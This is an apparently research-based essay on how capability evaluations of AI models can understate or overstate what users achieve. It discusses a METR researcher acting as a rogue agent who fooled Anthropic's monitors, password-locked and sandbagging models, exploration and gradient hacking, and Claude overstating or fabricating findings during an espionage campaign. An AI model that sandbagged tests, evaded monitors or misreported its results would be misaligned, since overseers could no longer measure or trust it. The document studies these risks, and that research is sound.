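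METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and also asked the companies what their own agents were doing. Asking helps with elicitation because employees had already been trying to get useful work out of the models, and some of them would probably have noticed if the agents were much more capable than the tests suggested. METR also counted as evidence the absence of events that one might have expected. The resulting bound applies to agents inside four companies in early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

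As part of the same work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort, though METR thought the monitors would have caught the plot almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An outsider with only an API (a connection for sending requests to the model) could not have run this test. Outsiders can also check a developer's reasoning, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

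In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. These *embedded evaluators* would work inside the company and could watch training and talk to staff. Later that month the leaders of six companies promised at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes, however, that these steps are voluntary.

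Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. In October Anthropic also gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the step but doubted that six people could audit such a company, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

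The two sides also had to settle who controls publication. Unnamed sources told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but wasn't seeking the right to approve full texts.

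OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. Three former OpenAI safety researchers made similar objections. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. It can't publish anything based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses.

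For the elicitation gap, what these agreements cover matters more than their terms. They mostly cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It makes sense to start there, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. But none of the first assessments Mowshowitz describes is an attempt to find the most that users could get a released model to do.

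### What better access would leave in place

If embedded evaluators took on that question, they could work on the finished model for longer, fine-tune it, and ask its developers which tools and prompts work best. That would deal with most of the specific problems METR had with o1. They would still need longer tasks and experts in more fields, and they couldn't attack a stranger's server.

Outside evaluators would also still be a small group. Six people working full time for four months put in about 4,000 hours, which 4,000 members of the public would match in an hour each. Most of those hours would be far less productive than a specialist's, but they would come from people with different jobs, tools and purposes. As METR (2024) warned, it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, even when outsiders can't fine-tune the model.

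The public's other advantage is that it acts later, and evaluators can do more to match this one. An embedded team that stays after release can retest an old model whenever a better scaffold appears. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than a single test at each model's release, and it carried out a second assessment between August and October 2026. Repeated tests are most useful when the developer still controls the model and can respond to a late discovery by restricting access or adding safeguards. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't take back the copies, even if evaluators discover that the model is more dangerous than they thought.

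## Can evaluators be given advantages that make up for the public's numbers?

Evaluators can partly make up for their small numbers with tools that ordinary users lack. The strongest is fine-tuning. When researchers have deliberately hidden an ability in a model, fine-tuning the model on a few correct examples has usually brought the ability back. This works best for abilities that a tester already knows to look for and can demonstrate. Even a well-equipped team can't try methods that nobody has invented yet. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can use most of the same tools.

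### What the tools do

A *helpful-only model* is a version that the developer has not trained to refuse requests. Testers who use it don't have to search for wordings that get past refusals, as users of the public version do. Fine-tuning gives testers a further advantage, because it can remove a recurring fault that users could only try to work around with prompts.

Evaluators who correct a model's errors by hand are imitating an improvement that nobody has made yet. Barnes told Asterisk that ARC did this with GPT-4 so that its safety judgement wouldn't depend on the model failing in one particular way. Another reason, she later told Filan, is that if every task fails at the same point, for example because the model can't use a browser, the tester learns nothing about how the model would handle the later steps.

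Testers can also have the model propose several actions and choose the best. Over a long task this can help enormously. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time finishes about once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes eight independent proposals at each step, the chance that at least one is good is

1 − (1/2)^8 = 99.6%,

and a person who always recognised the good one would get the model through all ten steps 96% of the time. Real choosers make mistakes, and a model's proposals tend to resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller. But a model that still fails with this much help is probably a long way from succeeding alone.

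Finally, a tester can pay now for as much computation as users will be able to afford in a few years. Extra computation produced some of the largest gains in the tests of recent models.

In the bell-curve model of skill, the best of a million users was 2.6 standard deviations ahead of the best of 50 testers. A tool closes that gap if it improves the testers' results as much as 2.6 standard deviations of skill would. But it gives them no advantage over people who also have the tool, such as anyone who has stolen the weights. So these advantages matter most when users can only send requests to a model that runs on its developer's servers.

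### METR's guidelines

In March 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, published guidelines for using such tools systematically. The guidelines were meant to help evaluators estimate what a moderate amount of further work could get out of a model, without doing all of that work themselves.

The evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and puts it in the best scaffold available. If there are several versions of the agent, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest. The evaluator can study the agent's failures on a set of development tasks and improve the agent as much as they like. They then measure it on a separate set of test tasks.

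Without separate development and test tasks, a tester could raise the score by writing hints for each task into the prompt, and the score would partly reflect those hints. A prompt that helps on tasks it was not written for can fairly be counted as part of the agent. Barnes told Filan that the test tasks should ideally differ from the development tasks about as much as the real world differs from the test tasks.

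METR sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | What happens when it appears on a test task |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | The evaluator repairs the run or counts it as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | The failure stands |
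| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | The evaluator repairs it, or lets it stand after trying to fix it on the development tasks |

The evaluator needs to fix every spurious failure, but can stop improving the agent after addressing all the major causes of failure on the development tasks, or the five biggest if fixing those only uncovers new ones.

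Spurious failures are not always easy to recognise. METR classes failures as bad habits if an attentive person with no expert knowledge could spot and correct them, and if they mostly go in the same direction. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a little training can probably shift that assumption, but a model that is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic may have poor judgement.

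The guidelines also include checks on the evaluator. An outsider can read the transcripts of failed runs to see whether each should count as a failure. The evaluator's choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score, since a developer that wanted to appear safe could abuse that freedom. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities are already familiar.

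At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to beat their test score by much. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try. This declaration is more useful than a claim that nobody could ever do better, because somebody can prove the declaration wrong.

But one rival team is a much weaker test than the public. If each team has a 2% chance of finding a large improvement, a single rival will fail 98% of the time, and its failure will appear to confirm the declaration. If 200 teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

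When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Abilities hidden behind a password

Testers can't easily measure how much they miss, because they don't know what a model could have done. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues got around this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models.

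Researchers trained a model to answer well when its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model without the password wrote code as badly as the far smaller Pythia-1B. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could tell how much of the ability each method had recovered.

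They counted a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but couldn't supply the capability itself, as pasting in a French–English dictionary would.

The main experiments covered code, mathematics, explanations of bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions. The results depended heavily on what training data the researchers had.

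| Training material | How much of the hidden performance returned |
|---|---|
| A single correct example | Often most of it, on tasks with long written answers |
| A few hundred correct answers | Most of it, on multiple-choice questions |
| Answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B | Only part of it in many cases, however many answers they used |
| No examples, but a check that marks the model's own answers | Most of it for code and bug explanations, less for mathematics |
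| The same check, on a model that writes random text | None |

A long answer probably teaches more than a multiple-choice answer because it shows the model hundreds of words of good work instead of one letter. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. But training on a subject they hadn't locked did little to restore the locked abilities.

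Greenblatt and colleagues argue that the poor result with Llama's answers weakens the conclusions from tests like Anthropic's of Claude 3, which checked for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning the model on answers from an earlier Claude. A model trained on a weaker model's answers may learn to perform below its ability.

When there were no examples, the researchers used forms of reinforcement learning. In one version, they had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds by chance. If it gets one answer in 100 right, the first round will contain about six correct answers. If it gets one in 100,000 right and doesn't improve, there is only a 27% chance of even one correct answer across all 50 rounds. Pythia-1B was so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produced anything worth reinforcing.

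### The Elicitation Game

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in a benchmark called the Elicitation Game. It included models with password locks and models that also had *circuit-breaking*, a kind of training that diverts a model's internal processing whenever it starts on a forbidden subject. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning did so when the task was to write code. A third method, activation steering, failed, though Le, Tan and Williams-King dispute this last result in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026).

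A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. The usual form of steering adds a fixed amount to them in some direction. Le and colleagues instead compare the activations when the model answers honestly with those when it underperforms. They take the direction v from one set to the other and move the model to the honest position, t\*, along it:

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

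Here h is the list of activations, and v has length one. The middle term removes the model's current position along the direction, and the last term adds the honest position.

The exact position matters. In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy hardly changed until about 60% of the way across, at roughly +30, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the lost performance. A tester who steered a little in the right direction would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

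Across eleven locked models, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. On the Elicitation Game's own locked models, it recovered 94% and 99% for two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. It did not restore the models trained with circuit-breaking.

For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues found the honest position by giving the model its password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. They suggest that a few honest examples could replace the password, but their main results don't test this. Their method also requires access to a model's internal activations, which outside evaluators often don't have. Fine-tuning on correct examples therefore remains the practical choice, and it is still the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions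 on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### Does a planted lock resemble a natural gap?

A password-locked model has a simple rule for when to do badly, and fine-tuning may only have to switch that rule off. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the model to be good at the hidden task before locking it, so the ability was easy to bring out. An ability that a model develops in ordinary training might be weaker, or depend on the context in a more complicated way.

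They tested part of this worry with a toy task, in which small models applied a series of simple functions to some numbers. Some models learned the lock only after their initial training, while others were trained with it from the start. Unlocking the models trained with it from the start took two to four times as many examples, though still only a few. On this evidence, the depth of the lock matters, but not enormously.

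GPT-3's arithmetic is the most famous gap that arose naturally, rather than from a rule telling the model to do badly. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on correct final answers might have taught it little about writing out steps, because the answers wouldn't have contained any. Examples can bring out a method only if they use it, so a tester who doesn't know the method may provide the wrong examples.

Password experiments also measure only part of the elicitation gap. Greenblatt and colleagues designed them to show whether a tester can recover abilities that some prompt would bring out. Users can get further gains, even from a model with no password lock, by using tools, scaffolds and long fine-tuning runs that teach it something new.

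### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also sandbag during a test, for instance if it expected a poor score to lead to its release. Barnes told Filan she doubted that models were doing this in 2024, because they would have had to plan the deception without writing anything down. That would have taken much more advanced reasoning than they could manage even in long written answers. Her argument is weaker for today's more capable models. Researchers have since found that leading models, when they know enough about how they are being trained, sometimes reason openly about avoiding good answers so that training won't reinforce them.

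Training on good examples can expose a model that is holding back, because training changes the model to give fewer wrong answers. A model that already has the ability needs only a small change to stop holding back, whereas a few examples won't teach the ability to a model that lacks it. A large jump in the score after very little training therefore suggests that the model had the ability all along.

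Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this in a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B: two that sandbagged on some tests, and three that had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which versions sandbagged.

The blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly.

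The training did, however, measure ability very well. A single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The blue team did so poorly because training also improved some of the harmless models, which made them look suspicious. An evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is can use the higher score without knowing why the earlier one was low.

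The example had to come from the task the models were sandbagging on. Training them on tests where they weren't sandbagging did not remove the sandbagging, and neither did training them not to refuse. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise found that training on an unlocked subject did little. Needing an example from the same task is a problem for dangerous-capability tests, because a tester may be unable to write a correct example of a dangerous task, or may have good reasons not to.

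Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being made to. They still recommend that developers train models on examples from the test to remove possible sandbagging.

Without examples, the tester has to rely on reinforcement learning, which a model can resist more easily by never trying a good answer. Researchers call this *exploration hacking* and have built models that do it on purpose. Those models resisted attempts to draw out their abilities on biosecurity tasks.

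In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that how far a test can be trusted depends on how the model could subvert it. He says tests that rely on prompts alone can be trusted only if the model knows nothing about its situation, because otherwise it might pretend to cooperate. Tests that use reinforcement learning require that the model not engage in exploration hacking. To defeat training on correct examples, a model would need *gradient hacking*, that is, arranging its own reasoning so that training doesn't have the intended effect. Barnes thought most deliberate schemes of that kind would be very difficult.

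She saw two cases in which correct examples would not be enough. The ability might be so far beyond people that nobody could write an example. Or the model might do the task badly in the human way but well in some other way that nobody had thought to demonstrate. In the second case, the model could still fail after training, and the tester would have no reason to suspect that it had the ability.

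### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public. So before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested the models' safety by acting as a well-equipped attacker. They fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

The resulting model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. This test is much stronger than prompting the ordinary version, since few attackers can train models as well as OpenAI can. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the test covered only two fields and the training methods OpenAI had in 2025.

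### The dispute over reliability

In 2023 Hubinger argued that fine-tuning and a lot of careful engineering would let evaluators measure capabilities reliably. He was defending policies under which a company stops scaling up its models when tests reveal a dangerous ability, and those policies depend on reliable tests. His claim covered only tests of what a model could do if it tried, not of what it would choose to do.

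Joe Collman and others objected that careful engineering covers only the failures a tester can imagine. Techniques such as step-by-step prompting appear often and without warning, and people build models into larger systems that can do more than the model alone. One critic agreed that special access gives an evaluator some way of competing with the whole world's ingenuity, but doubted it would be enough and thought finding out would take years of research.

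Hubinger accepted that he had probably overstated the claim, but still thought the problem was manageable. The gains from scaffolding had been small compared with the gains from building larger models. Evaluators could also test directly for the skills that would make a better scaffold worthwhile, such as whether a model can correct its own mistakes. A developer could keep its most capable model in-house, or share it only with partners whose scaffolds it could test.

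METR's experiment with GPT-4 supports him on the size of the gains, but the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 count against him. His suggestion about self-correction is useful because it would let the tester see, without inventing a new scaffold, when users were likely to get more from one. Restricting access would solve the problem most directly, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to release a model to everyone.

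Collman's objection seems decisive if a test has to cover every technique people will ever discover, but weaker if it only has to cover certain people for a few months.

### Who the testers stand in for

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has analysed when elicitation can put an upper bound on risk. Like Barnett and Thiergart, he requires testers to be at least as capable as the people they stand in for.

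Suppose a developer is worried about lone terrorists and hires 100 full-time contractors to attack its model. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are individually more skilled, so their failure is good evidence that the terrorists would fail too. The contractors are not more capable than everyone who works on open models, but they can read the same published research as the terrorists and so keep up with them as new techniques appear.

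No team can stand in for the whole research community. Clymer points out that scaffolds and training methods may improve radically after a developer publishes a model's weights, which could make the model much more dangerous over time. The developer can try to forecast those improvements. If the weights are secure on its own servers, it can also repeat the tests as methods advance and restrict the model if the results get worse. By Clymer's reasoning, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss could bound what attackers would achieve with 2025 methods, but not with those of 2028.

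Clymer treats sandbagging, in which the model itself holds back, as a separate problem. Training a model to be helpful should remove any reluctance that shows up on many kinds of task, such as a general dislike of harmful requests, but it may miss sandbagging that the model does only on a few important tests.

Fine-tuning can also miss sandbagging if the training tasks don't include one on which the model holds back. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, and the model sandbags only on the one that involves colluding with other AI systems. If the evaluator picks five tasks at random for training and tests the model on the other five, there is a 50% chance that the training set won't include the collusion task. The evaluator would then see the model fail that task and might conclude that it can't do it.

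Clymer worries less about gradient hacking than about ordinary problems, such as having too few examples or using human examples that show the model a strategy that doesn't suit it. On METR's RE-Bench tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts could easily do worse than one left to work in its own way. He also notes that experiments with planted locks can only show whether a method recovers performance that the researchers have already seen, not whether the model can reach a higher level that nobody has found.

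### When models can elicit themselves

Barnes told Filan that evaluations stop giving much assurance once a model can improve itself, or can put far more effort into eliciting its own abilities than the testers could. Suppose a team finds that a model has no good ideas for making a biological weapon. If the model can earn money, run many copies of itself and build its own scaffolds, it could repeat the team's search with a budget of billions of dollars. The team's failure would then be weak evidence about what that larger search might find.

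Copies of a single model pose a harder problem than a large public because they could work on the same goal all day and pass on everything they learned. Most users have other things to do, and they share their discoveries slowly and unevenly. Barnes's limit is one reason METR concentrated on whether models could operate independently and do AI research, since a model that can do both may be able to get around the results of every other test.

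Evaluators can use AI agents too, and to some extent they already use models. Jones and colleagues had a model write their test prompts, and the blue team in the sandbagging contest trained on examples from Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could also build scaffolds, sort failures and write practice tasks, which take up much of a small team's time.

But users have agents too. Suppose agents let everyone make 1,000 times as many attempts, so that 50 testers count as 50,000 and a million users count as a billion. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the public's lead shrinks from 2.6 standard deviations to about 1.8. If it follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, the lead stays at 9.9 standard deviations. These figures assume that agents' attempts are as varied as people's, but copies of one agent will tend to try the same things. Agents would therefore help testers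 most with work that mainly takes effort, and least where the public's advantage comes from its variety.

Testers gain more if their agents are better than the ones users have. A developer could lend them an unreleased model and far more computation than any user can afford. That advantage lasts only until the public gets similar agents, so testers would have to repeat the work as agents improve. They would also need a reason to trust the agent. If they suspect a model of sandbagging, they shouldn't rely on it to search for its own hidden abilities, though a model from another company might be suitable.

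Evaluators could also measure self-elicitation, which Barnes said interested METR. They could give a model a fixed budget to improve its own scaffold on development tasks, test the model with that scaffold on separate tasks, and repeat with larger budgets. If the score stops rising well before the largest budget they can afford, more effort of the same kind probably won't add much. If the score is still rising at that budget, it is only a lower bound.

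## When do evaluations overstate what users can do?

Evaluations overstate what users can do when users get less out of a model than the testers did, or when they can't use its output to get a result. In a 2025 laboratory trial, few novices completed a demanding sequence of biology tasks, and access to leading AI models made no clear difference. Skilled attackers did much better with a model from the same period. Whether an evaluation overstates or understates what users can do therefore depends on who is using the model and what they want from it.

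### Three quantities

To judge how dangerous a release would be, a developer needs to separate three quantities:

1. the most the model can do, with the best elicitation anyone manages;
2. what a particular user can obtain from it, given that user's skill and the product's safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans;
3. what that user can then achieve in the world.

An evaluator who tests a helpful-only model is trying to measure the most the model can do. Users can't get more than that out of the model itself, and a casual user of a well-guarded product may get much less. But what users can accomplish with the model's help also depends on their own skills and equipment. An expert who corrects the model's mistakes may achieve more than the model could alone. A novice with perfect instructions may lack the equipment or manual skill to follow them.

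Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 322 troubleshooting questions, suggest how far AI models working alone can outperform novices who use AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. Some of the gap between the novices and the models probably reflects newer models, but novices also have to ask the right question and decide whether to trust the answer.

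The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American company Scale AI. In the study, AI helped novices a great deal with computer-based work, despite the models' safeguards. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review suggests that *uplift*, the improvement AI gives a user, may be much greater for digital work than for laboratory work.

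### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested uplift in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to both AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together represented part of a virology workflow, of a kind that could be used for either medicine or a weapon.

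The participants knew the goal of each task but had no instructions. They had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so these can't explain a poor result.

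The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. On one of the three core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

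Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models tested could therefore have had no effect or even reduced success, but a very large average benefit from them is unlikely.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped with the core sequence, because far fewer people completed it than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that AI had no effect or that it doubled the odds. A non-significant result would occur about 95% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second, so it lowers the probability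 of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. (The actual counts, with slightly fewer successes in the AI group, lower it somewhat further.)

The novices' main difficulty may have been telling good advice from bad. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Yet one of those models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a researcher who worked on the trial noted in a post for METR (2026).

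Participants also left some of the models' abilities unused, with 40% of the AI group never uploading a photograph for the models to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show manual techniques. But heavier users of AI did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues checked, so more use alone would not have been enough. The researchers concluded that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained novices, while their own trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve.

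### What the trial can tell us about the models of 2026

The trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Most of the work used models released by June 2025. GPT-5 became available only after more than two-thirds of the sessions were complete, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk or what people could do with better tools built on top of the models.

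Researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), they report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This should help novices, although a missing manual skill could still hold them back whichever model they used. Only another laboratory trial could show how much the better advice helps.

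There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices planned a dangerous biological task on paper, using either the company's new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nobody tried out the plans. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a small sample with a significant outlier can't rule out a large effect, so the result is better described as inconclusive. Reflection has started on laboratory trials for more capable models.

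*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whose estimates of uplift range from no significant effect to 4.16, the figure from Zhang and colleagues. In one of these studies, uplift was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation. An estimate for one model and one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to other models or tasks.

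Trained scientists also seem to get less from AI in the laboratory than at the computer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it with laboratory work. Benchmarks may hide this difference. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

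Laboratory success doesn't translate directly into harm either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison between benchmark scores and professional standards. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that uses automated tests to check whether a model's fix (a *patch*) works. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in their normal work. The maintainers didn't know whether a given patch came from a person or an AI.

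Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

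Some of these patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

The models METR tested, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore didn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thought better prompting and elicitation would probably solve many of the remaining problems. A benchmark score can overstate what an agent delivers unaided while still understating what a developer could get from it by asking for corrections.

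Acceptance rates in live projects are harder to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that five projects merged 41% of the changes submitted by AI agents and 80% of those submitted by people. But people often merged their own work without anyone else's approval. Among changes that a third party had approved, the projects merged 95% of those from agents and 96% of those from people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), an analysis of 717 submissions by agents, also found that acceptance reflects how a project works as well as the agent's ability. METR's result is less affected by this problem, because its reviewers didn't know who had written each patch and nobody could approve their own.

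Maintainers also hold code to a higher standard than an attacker needs. A project may have to maintain code for years, so its maintainers care whether other people can read it. An exploit only has to work, perhaps only once. Patches that failed review for poor style would have been good enough for an attacker, but patches that didn't fix the problem would not.

### Networks without defenders

Cyber tests can overstate a model's abilities if the simulated network has no defenders, because the agent can make conspicuous mistakes and keep trying. In a real network, staff or monitoring software may notice the first mistake and lock the intruder out.

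Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated corporate network, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then stop the attack. The chance of getting through is

0.95^32 = 19%.

A model that finished every run of an undefended simulation would then succeed in about a fifth of real attacks, though the 5% is only an assumption and real defences vary a great deal. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried ten such networks would have an 88% chance of getting into at least one. Leaving out defenders therefore overstates an attacker's chances much more when the target is one particular organisation than when any of several will do.

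### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using Claude to break into company and government computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had built software around Claude Code that divided the operation into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive testing.

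The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful and took private data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. If "a handful" means about five, the attackers succeeded against about one target in six, which would be a poor score on a benchmark but was enough for espionage.

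Claude's errors limited the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Because the attackers kept going, Anthropic eventually detected the attack and, over the next ten days, banned their accounts as it found them.

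The biology novices also faced plausible wrong answers, but they couldn't check them as quickly as an attacker can try a password.

The campaign supports the premise that tools change after a test. The attackers relied mostly on existing open-source security programs, and their main contribution was software that connected them to Claude. The campaign is weaker evidence that evaluators had underestimated the model, because Anthropic didn't compare it with its pre-release tests. Anthropic wrote that it had expected such capabilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. Its account is also incomplete, because it could see only how the attackers used Claude.

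Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to individuals, had adopted this method. It adds that anyone can download software that provides much of the same scaffolding. One group had automated the work of changing its tools when security products detected them, so defences that stop a first attempt may not stop the next one.

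Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often attackers succeed. Only one case involved its most capable models, and it involved copying a model's abilities rather than using the model in an attack. Anthropic says the stronger safeguards on those models make them much less useful for attacks. If that's right, attackers could get much less from Anthropic's products than its models were capable of.

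### Errors in both directions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *evaluation gap* for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. Tests often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. But tests may also miss dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

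A simple model shows how one test can err in both directions. Let m be the success rate that testers measure. Let g be the factor by which a group of users gets more or less out of the model than the testers did, and let c be the share of those successes that also work in the real world. The group's real success rate is then

m × g × c.

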